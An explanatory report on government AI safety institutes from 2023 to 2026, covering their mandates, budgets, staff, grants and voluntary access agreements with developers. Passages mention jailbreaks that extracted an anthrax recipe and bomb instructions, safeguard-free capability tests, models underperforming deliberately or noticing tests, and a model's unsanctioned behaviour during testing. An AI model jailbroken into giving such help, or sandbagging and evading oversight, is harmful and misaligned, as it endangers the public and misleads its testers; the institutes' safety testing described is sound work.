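# What government AI safety institutes delivered from 2023 to 2026

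## What is a government AI safety institute, and how did the first ones come about?

A government AI safety institute is a public body that tests the most capable AI models, researches their risks and advises ministers about them. Britain launched the first in November 2023, and the United States announced its own the same week. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have since formed similar bodies. In most countries the institute cannot license a model, fine its developer or block its release. It has to persuade companies to act, and it usually sees unreleased models only because the companies let it.

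The British institute has been called the AI Safety Institute and the AI Security Institute, both abbreviated to AISI. Its American counterpart has had three names, so "the US centre" is the least confusing label for it.

### What an institute does

The models in question are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that train them, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, are called developers. Much of an institute's work is trying to get a developer's model to do something it should not. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four AISI experts doing this in London. A chatbot refused their direct requests for the ingredients of anthrax. They then ran an algorithm that sent it thousands of questions and prompts, and it eventually gave them a list of materials and a recipe.

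That was a safeguards test. Safeguards are the measures a developer adds so that a model refuses or blocks harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets the model to comply anyway. A capability evaluation measures what the model can do, whether or not its safeguards would normally allow it. In one of AISI's capability evaluations, models worked through a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. The two kinds of test can give different results, because repairing a safeguard makes a dangerous ability harder to reach without removing it.

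In pre-deployment testing, an outside body evaluates a model before its release, while the developer can still change it or hold it back. No law in Britain or the United States requires developers to allow this. Testers get access through voluntary memoranda with the companies, which governments have to maintain. In October 2026 the British minister for AI told Parliament that the government had spent the previous few weeks working with the companies and the US government "to retain access" for AISI (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*).

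Ministers gave AISI three jobs at the start, set out in the UK government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023): testing, basic safety research, and passing information between companies, governments, academics and the public. The tests were to cover help with weapons and cybercrime, weak safeguards and loss of human control, as well as bias, discrimination and effects on democracy. AISI can also advise ministers very directly. At the end of November 2026, its directors sent the prime minister an open letter, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

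The US centre has a narrower testing brief than AISI and a more commercial brief overall. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre tests for "demonstrable" risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and leads only the unclassified evaluations. It also compares American systems with those of adversaries, looks for back doors in foreign models and represents US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation", a task with no equivalent in AISI's founding paper.

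### How it differs from a regulator and from a private evaluator

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) draws a comparison with car safety. The US road-safety regulator crashes cars carrying test dummies into walls, analyses the data, shares it with the public, and sets national safety standards. An AI safety institute does the equivalent of the crash test and publishes some of the results, but it cannot set standards that AI developers must meet.

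British ministers wrote in AISI's founding paper that the institute "is not a regulator", that it would not be responsible for release decisions, and that its evaluations were not pass/fail tests. Nor would it designate any system as safe. The American position is much the same. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying of the checking of models, "we're not going to regulate it". President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a voluntary framework for early access to some models. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit.

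*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, warns that under a voluntary system a company can release a model without letting a public body test it first, keep quiet about an incident, or carry on when officials dispute that its model is safe. The ten gaps it lists in Britain's arrangements include missing powers over model access and missing powers to restrict or halt deployment.

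This may change. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reported in October that the government had tabled a clause to a cyber security bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their products. The committee still counted the powers as missing when it published on 18 November. The European Union's AI Office also does not fit the general description well. It has a mandate to evaluate frontier models, but it belongs to the European Commission, which enforces the EU's AI law.

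People have disagreed almost from the start about whether the lack of power is a defect. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*, from the spring of 2024, argues that AISI's approach was failing to provide proper assurance that AI systems are safe, and calls for statutory powers in place of voluntary access. The argument on the other side is that the science is immature. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* accepts that frontier AI may eventually need its own regulator, but records a debate about whether to create one while safety standards and the understanding of risk are still developing. The government's founding paper conceded that evaluations may fail to find the limits of what a model can do, so a "pass" would give too much assurance.

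That is a fair reason not to let a test result decide a release automatically, but a much weaker one for not giving the tester a right to run the test.

Private evaluators, like government institutes, have no legal powers. In 2023 the British government counted only a few private organisations that evaluated the most advanced systems. Developers did most evaluation themselves, and outsiders could not verify the results. Ministers argued that a public body would be free of commercial pressure, and that only governments could run tests that draw on very sensitive national security knowledge. The second argument is stronger, because a university group can look for jailbreaks but cannot easily check a model's answers against secret knowledge of how weapons work.

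The two kinds of body also work together. In October 2026 the company Scale AI published DualChem, a test of the risks models pose in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) presents the test as a product of Scale's partnership with the US centre.

### How the first two came about

The New York Times traces AISI to a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street, where Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Sunak remembers them telling him that AI's abilities were accelerating at a pace "surprising even to them". According to the joint statement published by the UK government, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they met on 24 May and discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats".

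Ministers had announced the organisation on 24 April, shortly before the May meeting, as a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million in funding. Foundation models are the large, broadly useful systems that underlie products like ChatGPT. Safety was only part of the Taskforce's job. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* lists its aims as "sovereign" national capability and wide adoption of safe and reliable models across the economy and public services, and cites the Covid-19 vaccine taskforce as the precedent. At the May meeting, the three chief executives agreed to work with the Taskforce, and leading developers later pledged to give it priority access to their systems.

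Over the next six months, safety became the body's main focus. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, was appointed chair in June and recalled in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that the responsible department had only one AI researcher at the time. In September the government renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce. In November it turned the safety research team into a permanent institute, AISI. The department kept the rest of the original mission, which was to find public-sector uses for AI and build up British capability.

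Sunak launched AISI at the end of the first global summit on AI safety, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* described the institute as the world's first. According to Hogarth, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at the summit. Eleven countries and the leading developers also agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations.

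Sunak had already promised the institute in a speech on 26 October, and the US announced its own between that speech and the British launch. Nextgov's *Commerce launches new safe AI center* (2023) dates the US announcement to the summit's opening day, a Wednesday, and describes it as part of the work under President Biden's executive order on AI. Britain already had a team at work, while the US Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* stated an intention to set up an institute. Some months later, when Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly as its first director, officials still wrote in NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* that the institute "will be established".

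### Foundings and renamings

Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced AISI's second name to Parliament in February 2025. The US centre received its second name that June, and MacKenzie noted in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that it would stay inside NIST. The date of its third name is less clear. NIST still lists an assessment of a Chinese model, published on 16 June 2026, under the old name, while Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used the new one on 12 October. The new name's odd wording follows the federal government's wider switch from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence", which Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*.

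| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 April 2023 | Britain announces funding for the Foundation Model Taskforce |
| 7 September 2023 | Britain renames it the Frontier AI Taskforce |
| 26 October 2023 | Sunak announces that Britain will set up an AI safety institute |
| 1 November 2023 | The United States announces the US AI Safety Institute |
| 2 November 2023 | Britain launches the AI Safety Institute (AISI) |
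| By May 2024 | Japan and Singapore have institutes |
| May 2024 | The United States announces an International Network of AI Safety Institutes at the Seoul summit; it is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science |
| November 2024 | Canada launches its AI Safety Institute |
| 14 February 2025 | AISI becomes the AI Security Institute |
| 3 June 2025 | The US institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
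| By May 2026 | Australia opens an AI security centre |
| By 12 October 2026 | CAISI becomes the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |

### How to judge what they delivered

It is easy to describe these bodies by their budgets or their publications, and neither settles whether they have made anyone safer. Four steps lie between the money and the result:

1. Inputs are what an institute receives, chiefly money, staff and access to models.
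2. Outputs are what it produces with them, such as tests, software tools and research papers.
3. Uptake means that someone acts on an output. A developer repairs a safeguard, say, or a minister changes a policy.
4. The outcome is less risk than there would otherwise have been.

Each step can fail even if the previous one succeeds, but official accounts tend to treat the last two as one. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, for example, says AISI's findings help companies strengthen their safeguards and presents improved safety as the automatic result.

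An institute's outcomes are hard to measure because they must be compared with a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened had the institute not existed. Suppose an institute reports 40 jailbreaks to a developer in a year and the developer fixes every one. That is a large output with complete uptake, but if the developer's own staff and outside researchers would have caught 36 of them just as early, the institute contributed only four fixes. Even those four may have reduced the risk very little if an attacker can find another jailbreak in an afternoon or download a different model that gives the same help.

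The numbers are invented, but the situation is realistic. Xander Davies, who leads an AISI team that attacks models' safeguards, told The New York Times that companies try to fix what the team finds and report back. This is good evidence that companies act on the findings. Outside researchers also regularly find dangerous gaps. Academics in Italy, working without the support of a government institute, used poetry to get bomb-related instructions out of a model. AISI has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested, which could mean that its testers are very good or that gaps are very common. If gaps are very common, fixing any one of them is less valuable.

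The comparison can also miss some of an institute's value, because a developer that expects an outside test may do more of its own testing first, and that extra testing would not appear in the institute's findings. An institute's value also depends on what would have happened without it. Without AISI, Britain might have had no one in government able to examine a frontier model, in which case almost any competent testing is a gain. Or pressure to legislate sooner might have produced a regulator with a right of access, and a voluntary institute is less impressive by that standard.

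## What money and staff did they get, and what research did they fund?

On published figures, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) receives roughly eight to nine times as much money a year as the US centre. AISI puts its funding at £66 million per financial year. That is about $88 million at the exchange rate used by The New York Times, which reported in May 2026 that the US centre would receive about $10 million that year. The newspaper also reported that AISI had £360 million of government money behind it, about $480 million, but that sum must cover several years, so comparing it with the US centre's annual figure overstates the gap. The Associated Press, in a November 2026 story carried by ABC News, put the US centre's allocation at about one-eighth of AISI's annual budget.

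Much of AISI's money comes from the June 2025 spending review, in which the Treasury set budgets for several years. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that AISI would get £240 million of the £2 billion for the government's AI action plan. The £2 billion covers the financial years 2026-27 to 2029-30, according to Highways Magazine, so an even split would give AISI £60 million a year. Adding the £100 million announced for the Taskforce in 2023 makes £340 million, close to The New York Times' total. But the newspaper does not break down its figure, and some of the £100 million may not have gone to the safety team, because the Taskforce had other jobs besides safety.

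In October 2026 ministers promised AISI another £120 million for testing, research and technical standards. The AISI entry in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives no period for the money, so the yearly amount is unclear. Spread over the three financial years from 2027-28 to 2029-30, it would add £40 million a year and take AISI's annual funding to about £100 million. Spread over ten years, it would add £12 million a year. The package's new money for AI security also included a larger sum, £165 million, for a new National AI Biosecurity Initiative.

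| Body | Amount | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation Model Taskforce, later AISI | £100 million | Initial funding, announced April 2023 | UK government |
| AISI | £240 million | Four financial years from 2026-27 | Civil Service World, Highways Magazine |
| AISI | £66 million | One financial year | AI Security Institute |
| AISI | £360 million | Several years, unspecified (reported May 2026) | The New York Times |
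| AISI | £120 million extra | Unspecified (announced October 2026) | HM Treasury |
| US centre | $10 million | One year (reported November 2026) | ABC News |

The British rows overlap, so adding them up would count some of the money twice. They are also all allocations or promises, not records of what AISI spent. In March 2026 the government answered a parliamentary question about what it was doing to strengthen AISI's capacity and resources. Baroness Lloyd's reply, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), described AISI's agreements with foreign partners but gave no figure for money or staff.

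In addition to its budget, AISI has priority access to publicly funded computing worth more than £1.5 billion, through the national AI Research Resource and the exascale supercomputing programme. Other researchers share these machines, so the £1.5 billion figure overstates AISI's own use. Frontier-scale evaluations take a lot of computing, which a testing body without such access would have to pay for out of its own budget.

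The US centre's $10 million (about £7.5 million) would pay roughly 50 people at the top of AISI's normal salary range, with nothing left for computers, office space or contractors. OpenAI, one of the companies whose models the centre exists to test, has asked US policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

Comparable figures for the other institutes are harder to find. The New York Times lists seven more countries with similar bodies but gives no budgets for those bodies.

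### Staff and pay

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had one AI researcher in mid-2023. Its new institute, AISI, hired 23 more in the months after October 2023, along with leaders from DeepMind and Oxford, according to the AI Security Institute's *Third progress report*. Computer Weekly reported that AISI also planned to open a San Francisco office in the summer of 2024, to be close to the leading developers and the people who might otherwise work for them. DSIT (2026) wrote in its annual report for the year to March 2026 that AISI had grown to over 100 technical staff.

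AISI has more than 100 technical staff and counts its policy, operations and strategy teams separately, so its total headcount is probably higher than the roughly 100 employees The New York Times reports. The technical count is more useful here because technical staff are the ones who can examine a model in detail.

AISI's staff and leaders came from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Adam Beaumont, who was running AISI by late 2025, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer until September 2026, had led the governance team at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind. Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known researchers in machine learning, sits on the advisory board.

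AISI staff other than senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000) a year, which is high for the British civil service but low for the AI labour market. Many gave up pay packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies, according to The New York Times, and some call their time in government a "tour of duty". Ian Hogarth, the chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 it was heading for a possible valuation of $900 billion.

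Pay could still matter, because this evidence covers only the people who accepted £145,000, not those who turned it down. The New York Times calls recruitment a challenge for AISI. The pay ceiling also probably favours people who care a lot about the mission or who can afford a few years on less money, which may help with motivation but leaves fewer candidates.

Technical salaries account for less than half of AISI's budget. If 100 technical staff all earned the maximum, their salaries would cost £14.5 million a year, or 22% of £66 million. Much of the rest presumably goes to pensions, other teams, computing, contractors and grants, but the headline figures do not include a breakdown.

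Few equivalent facts are available about the US centre. The Associated Press calls it "tiny" and reports departures, but doesn't say how many technical staff it has. The centre has also had several directors in quick succession. Its $10 million budget puts a rough upper limit on the number of specialists it can employ, well below AISI's headcount.

### Hiring outside the normal rules

Slow hiring was a problem for AISI, as well as salary. The British civil service normally fills jobs through fair and open competition, which takes time, but leading AI researchers expect to start work about a week after applying. In 2024 AISI raised this problem with the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service appointments.

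Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act allows the Civil Service Commission to exempt appointments from open competition where the needs of the civil service justify it. AISI's department argued that it had to set up the team fast for an urgent goal, and that nobody elsewhere in government had the skills. According to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), the two bodies then piloted "Class Approvals" under this law. The Commission approved a type of role and a way of filling it, and AISI could recruit a small number of people within those limits. Candidates still had to pass several technical and behavioural interviews.

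The Commission monitored the results, and once it was satisfied with AISI's reporting, it raised the department's allowance of exempt appointments. It has since extended the approach to other organisations. This is one of the clearer cases of AISI changing how government works, though it isn't directly related to testing models. Irving also writes in *Reflections on AISI* (2026), a post about leaving the institute, that government friction has in many ways fallen over time, because teams that use their freedom to produce results tend to be given more.

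The evidence that AISI succeeded in recruiting top technical talent is thin. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with bringing such people into government despite the lower salaries there. For this it cites the Commission's own article, which describes a scheme the Commission helped to design and does not say how many people AISI hired through it. The Commission's published list of approved exceptions covers only Pay Band 2, a senior grade, and above, so it would miss most of the researchers and engineers.

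Hiring through exceptions will also lead to turnover, even if everyone is happy, because the Commission describes exceptions as a way to get specialist skills for a fixed period. The institute will therefore have to keep persuading new people to take the pay cut.

### Who has left

Several of AISI's leaders left or changed roles in 2026. Irving, who joined in April 2024, announced that he would return to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and start a nonprofit for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended. He kept an advisory role at AISI and invited experienced research directors to apply to replace him.

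Leung gave up two full-time jobs at the end of September, as AISI's chief technology officer and as the prime minister's adviser on AI, citing personal circumstances. She became AISI's vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). AISI also changed directors. Beaumont signed its review of 2025 as director, and The New York Times described him as interim director the following May. By the end of November AISI had two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell.

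Neither Irving nor Leung left for a developer, and both kept a formal link to AISI. More of the senior people whose moves are documented here have gone from developers into government than the reverse. The obvious worry about a body like AISI is that researchers will spend two years there learning how government breaks a model's safeguards, then take that knowledge to the companies it tests, at many times the salary.

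That is weak evidence about the other hundred or so. The published headcounts cover only staff in post, and do not show how many people have left, how long they stayed or where they went. A team of 100 that replaced half its members every year would have the same headcount as a team of 100 that nobody left. The turnover rate would be a better guide than headcount to how durable the capacity is.

A move to a developer could also have some benefit, since a former AISI tester may reduce risk more by improving a company's safeguards from the inside than by reporting the flaws from outside. The harder problem is that staff still at the institute who expect to apply to the companies later have some reason to avoid making enemies there. Hogarth sold shares to deal with a financial conflict of interest, but that does not help with a conflict over a future job.

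### Research grants

Besides doing its own research, AISI has run three main grant schemes for outside researchers. For each, the sum announced at launch is a poor guide to what researchers received.

The Systemic AI Safety Grants came first. The government announced them at the Seoul summit in May 2024 with £8.5 million. "Systemic" refers to the effects of AI spreading through health care, energy grids or elections, as opposed to what a single model can do in a test. Werner (2024), in *UK Government Launches £8.5 Million Grants Program to Boost AI Safety Research*, reported in a later update that around 20 projects had won funding in February 2025, on subjects including deepfakes in elections. Cummings (2026), in *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects*, puts the awards at up to £200,000 each and about £4 million in total. With 20 projects, that total is right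 only if nearly every one got the maximum.

By these figures, AISI had awarded less than half of the £8.5 million. Cummings writes that it planned further rounds with larger grants, which may account for the rest. Both sources are weak, since they are a company's blog and a grants-listing site. They also disagree on timing, as Cummings presented the awards as news a year after the date Werner gives.

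The UK government launched the smaller Challenge Fund on 5 March 2025, with £5 million for research on security threats such as criminal misuse and the failure of critical systems. The AI Security Institute also wanted the fund to bring its staff closer to academic researchers. The official notice from Contracts Finder (2025) lists grants of £50,000 to £200,000, so the full £5 million would pay for 25 to 100 projects. Applications closed on 1 August 2025. The notice gives 1 April 2026 as both the start and end date of the contract, which looks like an administrative entry and is poor evidence of when any research began. The notice's status was "closed", which can mean either that applications were still under consideration or that there were no suitable offers, so it is unclear how much of the £5 million reached researchers.

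The Alignment Project is the largest and best documented of the three. It opened in the summer of 2025 with £15 million. Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme* lists partners including the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Amazon Web Services, the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million, nearly half of the increase, and Microsoft and others also contributed. The first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

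Official descriptions of the £27 million differ slightly. In February ministers said that it "will now be made available through the fund" and that a second round would follow. The AI Security Institute says on the project's website that it awarded over £27 million to over 60 projects in the first round alone, in grants of up to £1 million. If the website is right, the average grant was about £450,000 and the second round needs new money. If ministers were describing the whole fund, the first projects received less. Either way, awards are usually paid in stages, so much of the money may not have been paid out yet.

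The Alignment Project is also the main documented case of other national institutes funding research alongside AISI. Its funders include the Canadian institute, Australia's AI Safety Institute and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, though the published totals do not separate their shares. The US centre could hardly match a scheme of this size, since £27 million ($36 million at the exchange rate used above) is more than three and a half years of its entire allocation.

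AISI's partners therefore deserve some of the credit for the money. The more than £15 million in grants that AISI says it can "mobilize" comes partly from them, not only from AISI's own £66 million. Attracting outside money is an achievement, but it also means that OpenAI, whose models AISI tests, pays for about a fifth of AISI's largest grant fund. This is little reason to distrust AISI's test results, because the grants go to outside researchers and the sum is small beside AISI's budget. There would be more reason for distrust if developers came to supply most of the fund.

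Demand for the money was high. Beaumont (2025) wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that the programmes AISI launched or expanded that year had attracted thousands of proposals. The Systemic grants and the Alignment Project together have about 80 documented awards. It is much less clear what the funded researchers have found. By early December 2026, the Alignment Project's first grantees had had less than ten months, which is short for academic research even with AI doing more of the work. The Systemic grantees have had longer, if Werner's date is right, but their scheme has the poorest public record. Beaumont's review does include prominent research, such as a study of AI persuasion in *Science* with over 76,000 participants, but AISI's own team published that study, so it is not a result of the grants.

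People disagree about whether AISI should fund research at all. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that it should not become a funder, because its technical staff are its most critical asset and it must not overstretch them. Irving makes the best case for paying outsiders, although he is defending independent research in general rather than these schemes. He argues that safety teams at developers tend to work within a fairly narrow set of strategies, partly because of groupthink, and that nobody knows whether those strategies will be enough. When he left DeepMind, he thought most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside the companies, which have the models and the computing power, but he now calls that "a bad take". He concedes that some experiments are still easiest inside a company, such as those that need full access to the inner workings of a frontier model.

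The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Irving's argument is about who should do the research and Cavanaugh and Camilleri's is about who should spend time running the grants. If another funder handled the administration and AISI advised on which topics to fund, a grant programme could support the independent work Irving wants without AISI's best testers having to read thousands of proposals.

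## What access to unreleased models did developers agree to, and did they keep to it?

Developers have promised the British and American institutes early access to their models, but the terms are so loose that it is hard to show anyone has broken them. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all let AISI test their models. In September 2026 news organisations reported that Anthropic had released a model without giving it to AISI first. The White House then asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. It had reportedly dropped the request by 11 October. None of these events clearly broke a published agreement.

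### What each kind of access lets a tester learn

"Access" can mean anything from an ordinary customer account to the developer's training records. With the simplest kind, the tester sends prompts and reads the answers, which is enough to check safeguards because most attackers would have to work the same way. In the spring of 2026, AISI's testers took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The New York Times. But prompts alone are a poor measure of what a model can do, because a refusal looks the same whether or not the model is able to answer.

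To measure what a model can do, testers need a version with its safeguards weakened or removed. In the summer of 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Such a test is useful even if the public version will have strong safeguards, because someone may find a jailbreak or steal the model. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, has said that AI companies do not have the security to stop a hostile country from stealing their models. Butcher (2026) repeats this warning in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*.

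Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. A tester who can read it has a better chance of telling whether a model was unable to do a task or deliberately underperformed, and whether it noticed it was being tested. The written reasoning can leave things out, so testers can't rely on it alone.

Knowing how a model was trained helps testers interpret its scores. If the test problems were in the training data, for instance, a high score may only show that the model memorized them. Access to the model's internal computations would let testers study more than the text it produces. But this is also the sort of information competitors would most like to have, so developers have a commercial reason to withhold it.

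The version a tester gets also matters, because an early test can go out of date within weeks. Developers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, as they train it. AISI tested a newer checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview about a month after the model's launch. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that this checkpoint completed a simulated network attack in six of ten attempts. The April version had completed it in three of ten, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

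### From Bletchley to the American memoranda

Developers made their first promise at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that agreed to voluntary safety testing, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI, Anthropic To Share AI Models With US Government*. This was a political understanding with governments, and individual companies agreed to more detailed terms later.

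AISI announced in February 2024 that it had begun testing models before release, but the press reported that spring that developers were giving it less early access than they had promised. AISI's first published results, in May, came from an exercise on publicly available models. This is consistent with the press reports but does not prove them, because AISI could have tested unreleased models and kept the results private.

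The US institute signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI in summer 2024. Each company would give it access to "major new models" before and after their public release, according to NIST's announcement of 29 August, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute would also research with each company how to evaluate capabilities and risks and how to reduce those risks. It planned to work closely with AISI in suggesting safety improvements to both companies. The memoranda were not legally binding (Jackson 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

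OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the deal and wrote that it was important for testing to happen "at the national level", according to SC Media. One federal tester is also easier for a company to deal with than a separate one in each state.

Anthropic and OpenAI each provided access to an unreleased model within four months of agreeing to do so. The American and British institutes had agreed in April 2024 to test models together and share access to them. They published a joint pre-deployment evaluation of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and another of OpenAI's o1 in December.

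The Trump administration later renegotiated the memoranda. In May 2026 a Commerce Department spokesperson described the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI as "ongoing" and said they reflected "updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The government said the changes brought the memoranda into line with the commerce secretary's directives and the president's AI Action Plan. It did not say when it made the changes or which clauses they affected.

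On 5 May 2026 the US centre also announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives more detail than the 2024 announcement did:

- The centre can evaluate models before release and assess them again afterwards.
- The agreements support testing in classified environments, and evaluators from across government may take part.
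- Developers "frequently" provide models with reduced or removed safeguards, which describes what they do and not what they must do.

The 2024 announcement mentioned neither classified testing nor reduced safeguards. It did mention AISI as a partner, and the 2026 one does not.

By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. This is good evidence that developers were sharing models before release. But the total also includes evaluations done after release, so the centre may have seen fewer than 40 models early.

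### The British agreements

Britain's best-documented agreement is with Google DeepMind, and the part about testing is very short. The company will give AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models", according to DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025). The rest mostly covers other subjects, such as scientific research, a version of Google's Gemini model for English schools and a possible "Gemini for Government" offer. The memorandum is voluntary and not legally binding, and it lasts 36 months, until about the end of 2028.

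Isaac and Larter (2025) write in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* that Google DeepMind had been letting AISI test its most capable models since November 2023. Their post for the company announced a separate research memorandum, which covers joint publications and work on monitoring models' chains of thought. They say it includes shared access to "proprietary models, data and ideas", while AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* lists only data and ideas. The memorandum may give AISI's researchers useful material about how models work, but neither account includes a promise of training details for any particular model.

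AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft on 5 May 2026, the same day as the US centre. The partnership covers evaluating high-risk capabilities, testing safeguards and researching how society can cope with AI's effects.

AISI has described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "ongoing voluntary collaborations". Anthropic said in September 2025 that government testers had received its systems at several stages of development (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). This is better than a single test just before launch, because the developer still has time to change the model.

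| Date | Parties | Access to models | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Governments and leading developers at Bletchley | Voluntary safety testing | Political understanding |
| 29 August 2024 | US institute with Anthropic and OpenAI, separately | Major new models, before and after release | Joint research and safety feedback; not legally binding; later renegotiated |
| 11 December 2025 | UK government with Google DeepMind | "Priority technical access" to frontier models | 36 months; not legally binding |
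| 5 May 2026 | US centre with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Models before and after release | Classified testing; other agencies may take part |
| 5 May 2026 | AISI with Microsoft | Evaluation of high-risk capabilities and safeguards | Research on societal resilience |

The American announcements and Britain's memorandum with Google DeepMind do not specify how many days before release testers should get access, so a company could hand over a model the evening before launch and still say that it had kept its promise. They also give the tester no right to publish its results and set no penalty for a developer that declines.

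Flexible timing can be justified. The US centre says its agreements needed flexibility so that it could respond quickly to advances in AI, and a testing period that suits a small update could be far too short for a model with new abilities. But the need for flexibility doesn't explain why testers have no right to publish. Without that right, a tester that wants access to a developer's future models has a reason not to speak publicly about those it has already tested.

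### How voluntary was it in 2026?

A developer that refused the US centre would not break any law, but by mid-2026 the government had other ways to pressure it. President Trump's order of 2 June called for a voluntary process in which developers would share models 30 days before a broader release. Later that month, OpenAI executives said the process did not yet exist, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*.

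Ten days after the order, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used export controls against Anthropic. His letter told the company to suspend access to two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States". The wording comes from *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI. The dispute was partly about a jailbreak that adversaries might be able to exploit. Anthropic found Lutnick's instruction so awkward to apply that it cut off all its customers.

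Read literally, the directive covered everyone at AISI except its American employees. Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost the offer within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for a limited group of institutions in late June but kept its restrictions on Fable 5 until July. AISI had used Mythos 5 by 4 August, when it published a report on the model's unsanctioned behaviour during a test.

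OpenAI had a similar but milder experience. The White House asked it to limit its next release, and Altman told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI complied by restricting GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted. A White House official said, however, that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies", in a statement carried by Quartz (2026).

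That is formally true, but the government had just forced Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, to switch off two models. Fear of the same treatment can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI had begun working with officials on the release before the order to Anthropic.

In July the government began approving the lists of partners who could use the companies' restricted models, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, which cites CNBC's unnamed sources. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) reported that by early August officials were finalising a security review for "closed" models, which outsiders cannot download, and that it was unclear whether they would publish the details.

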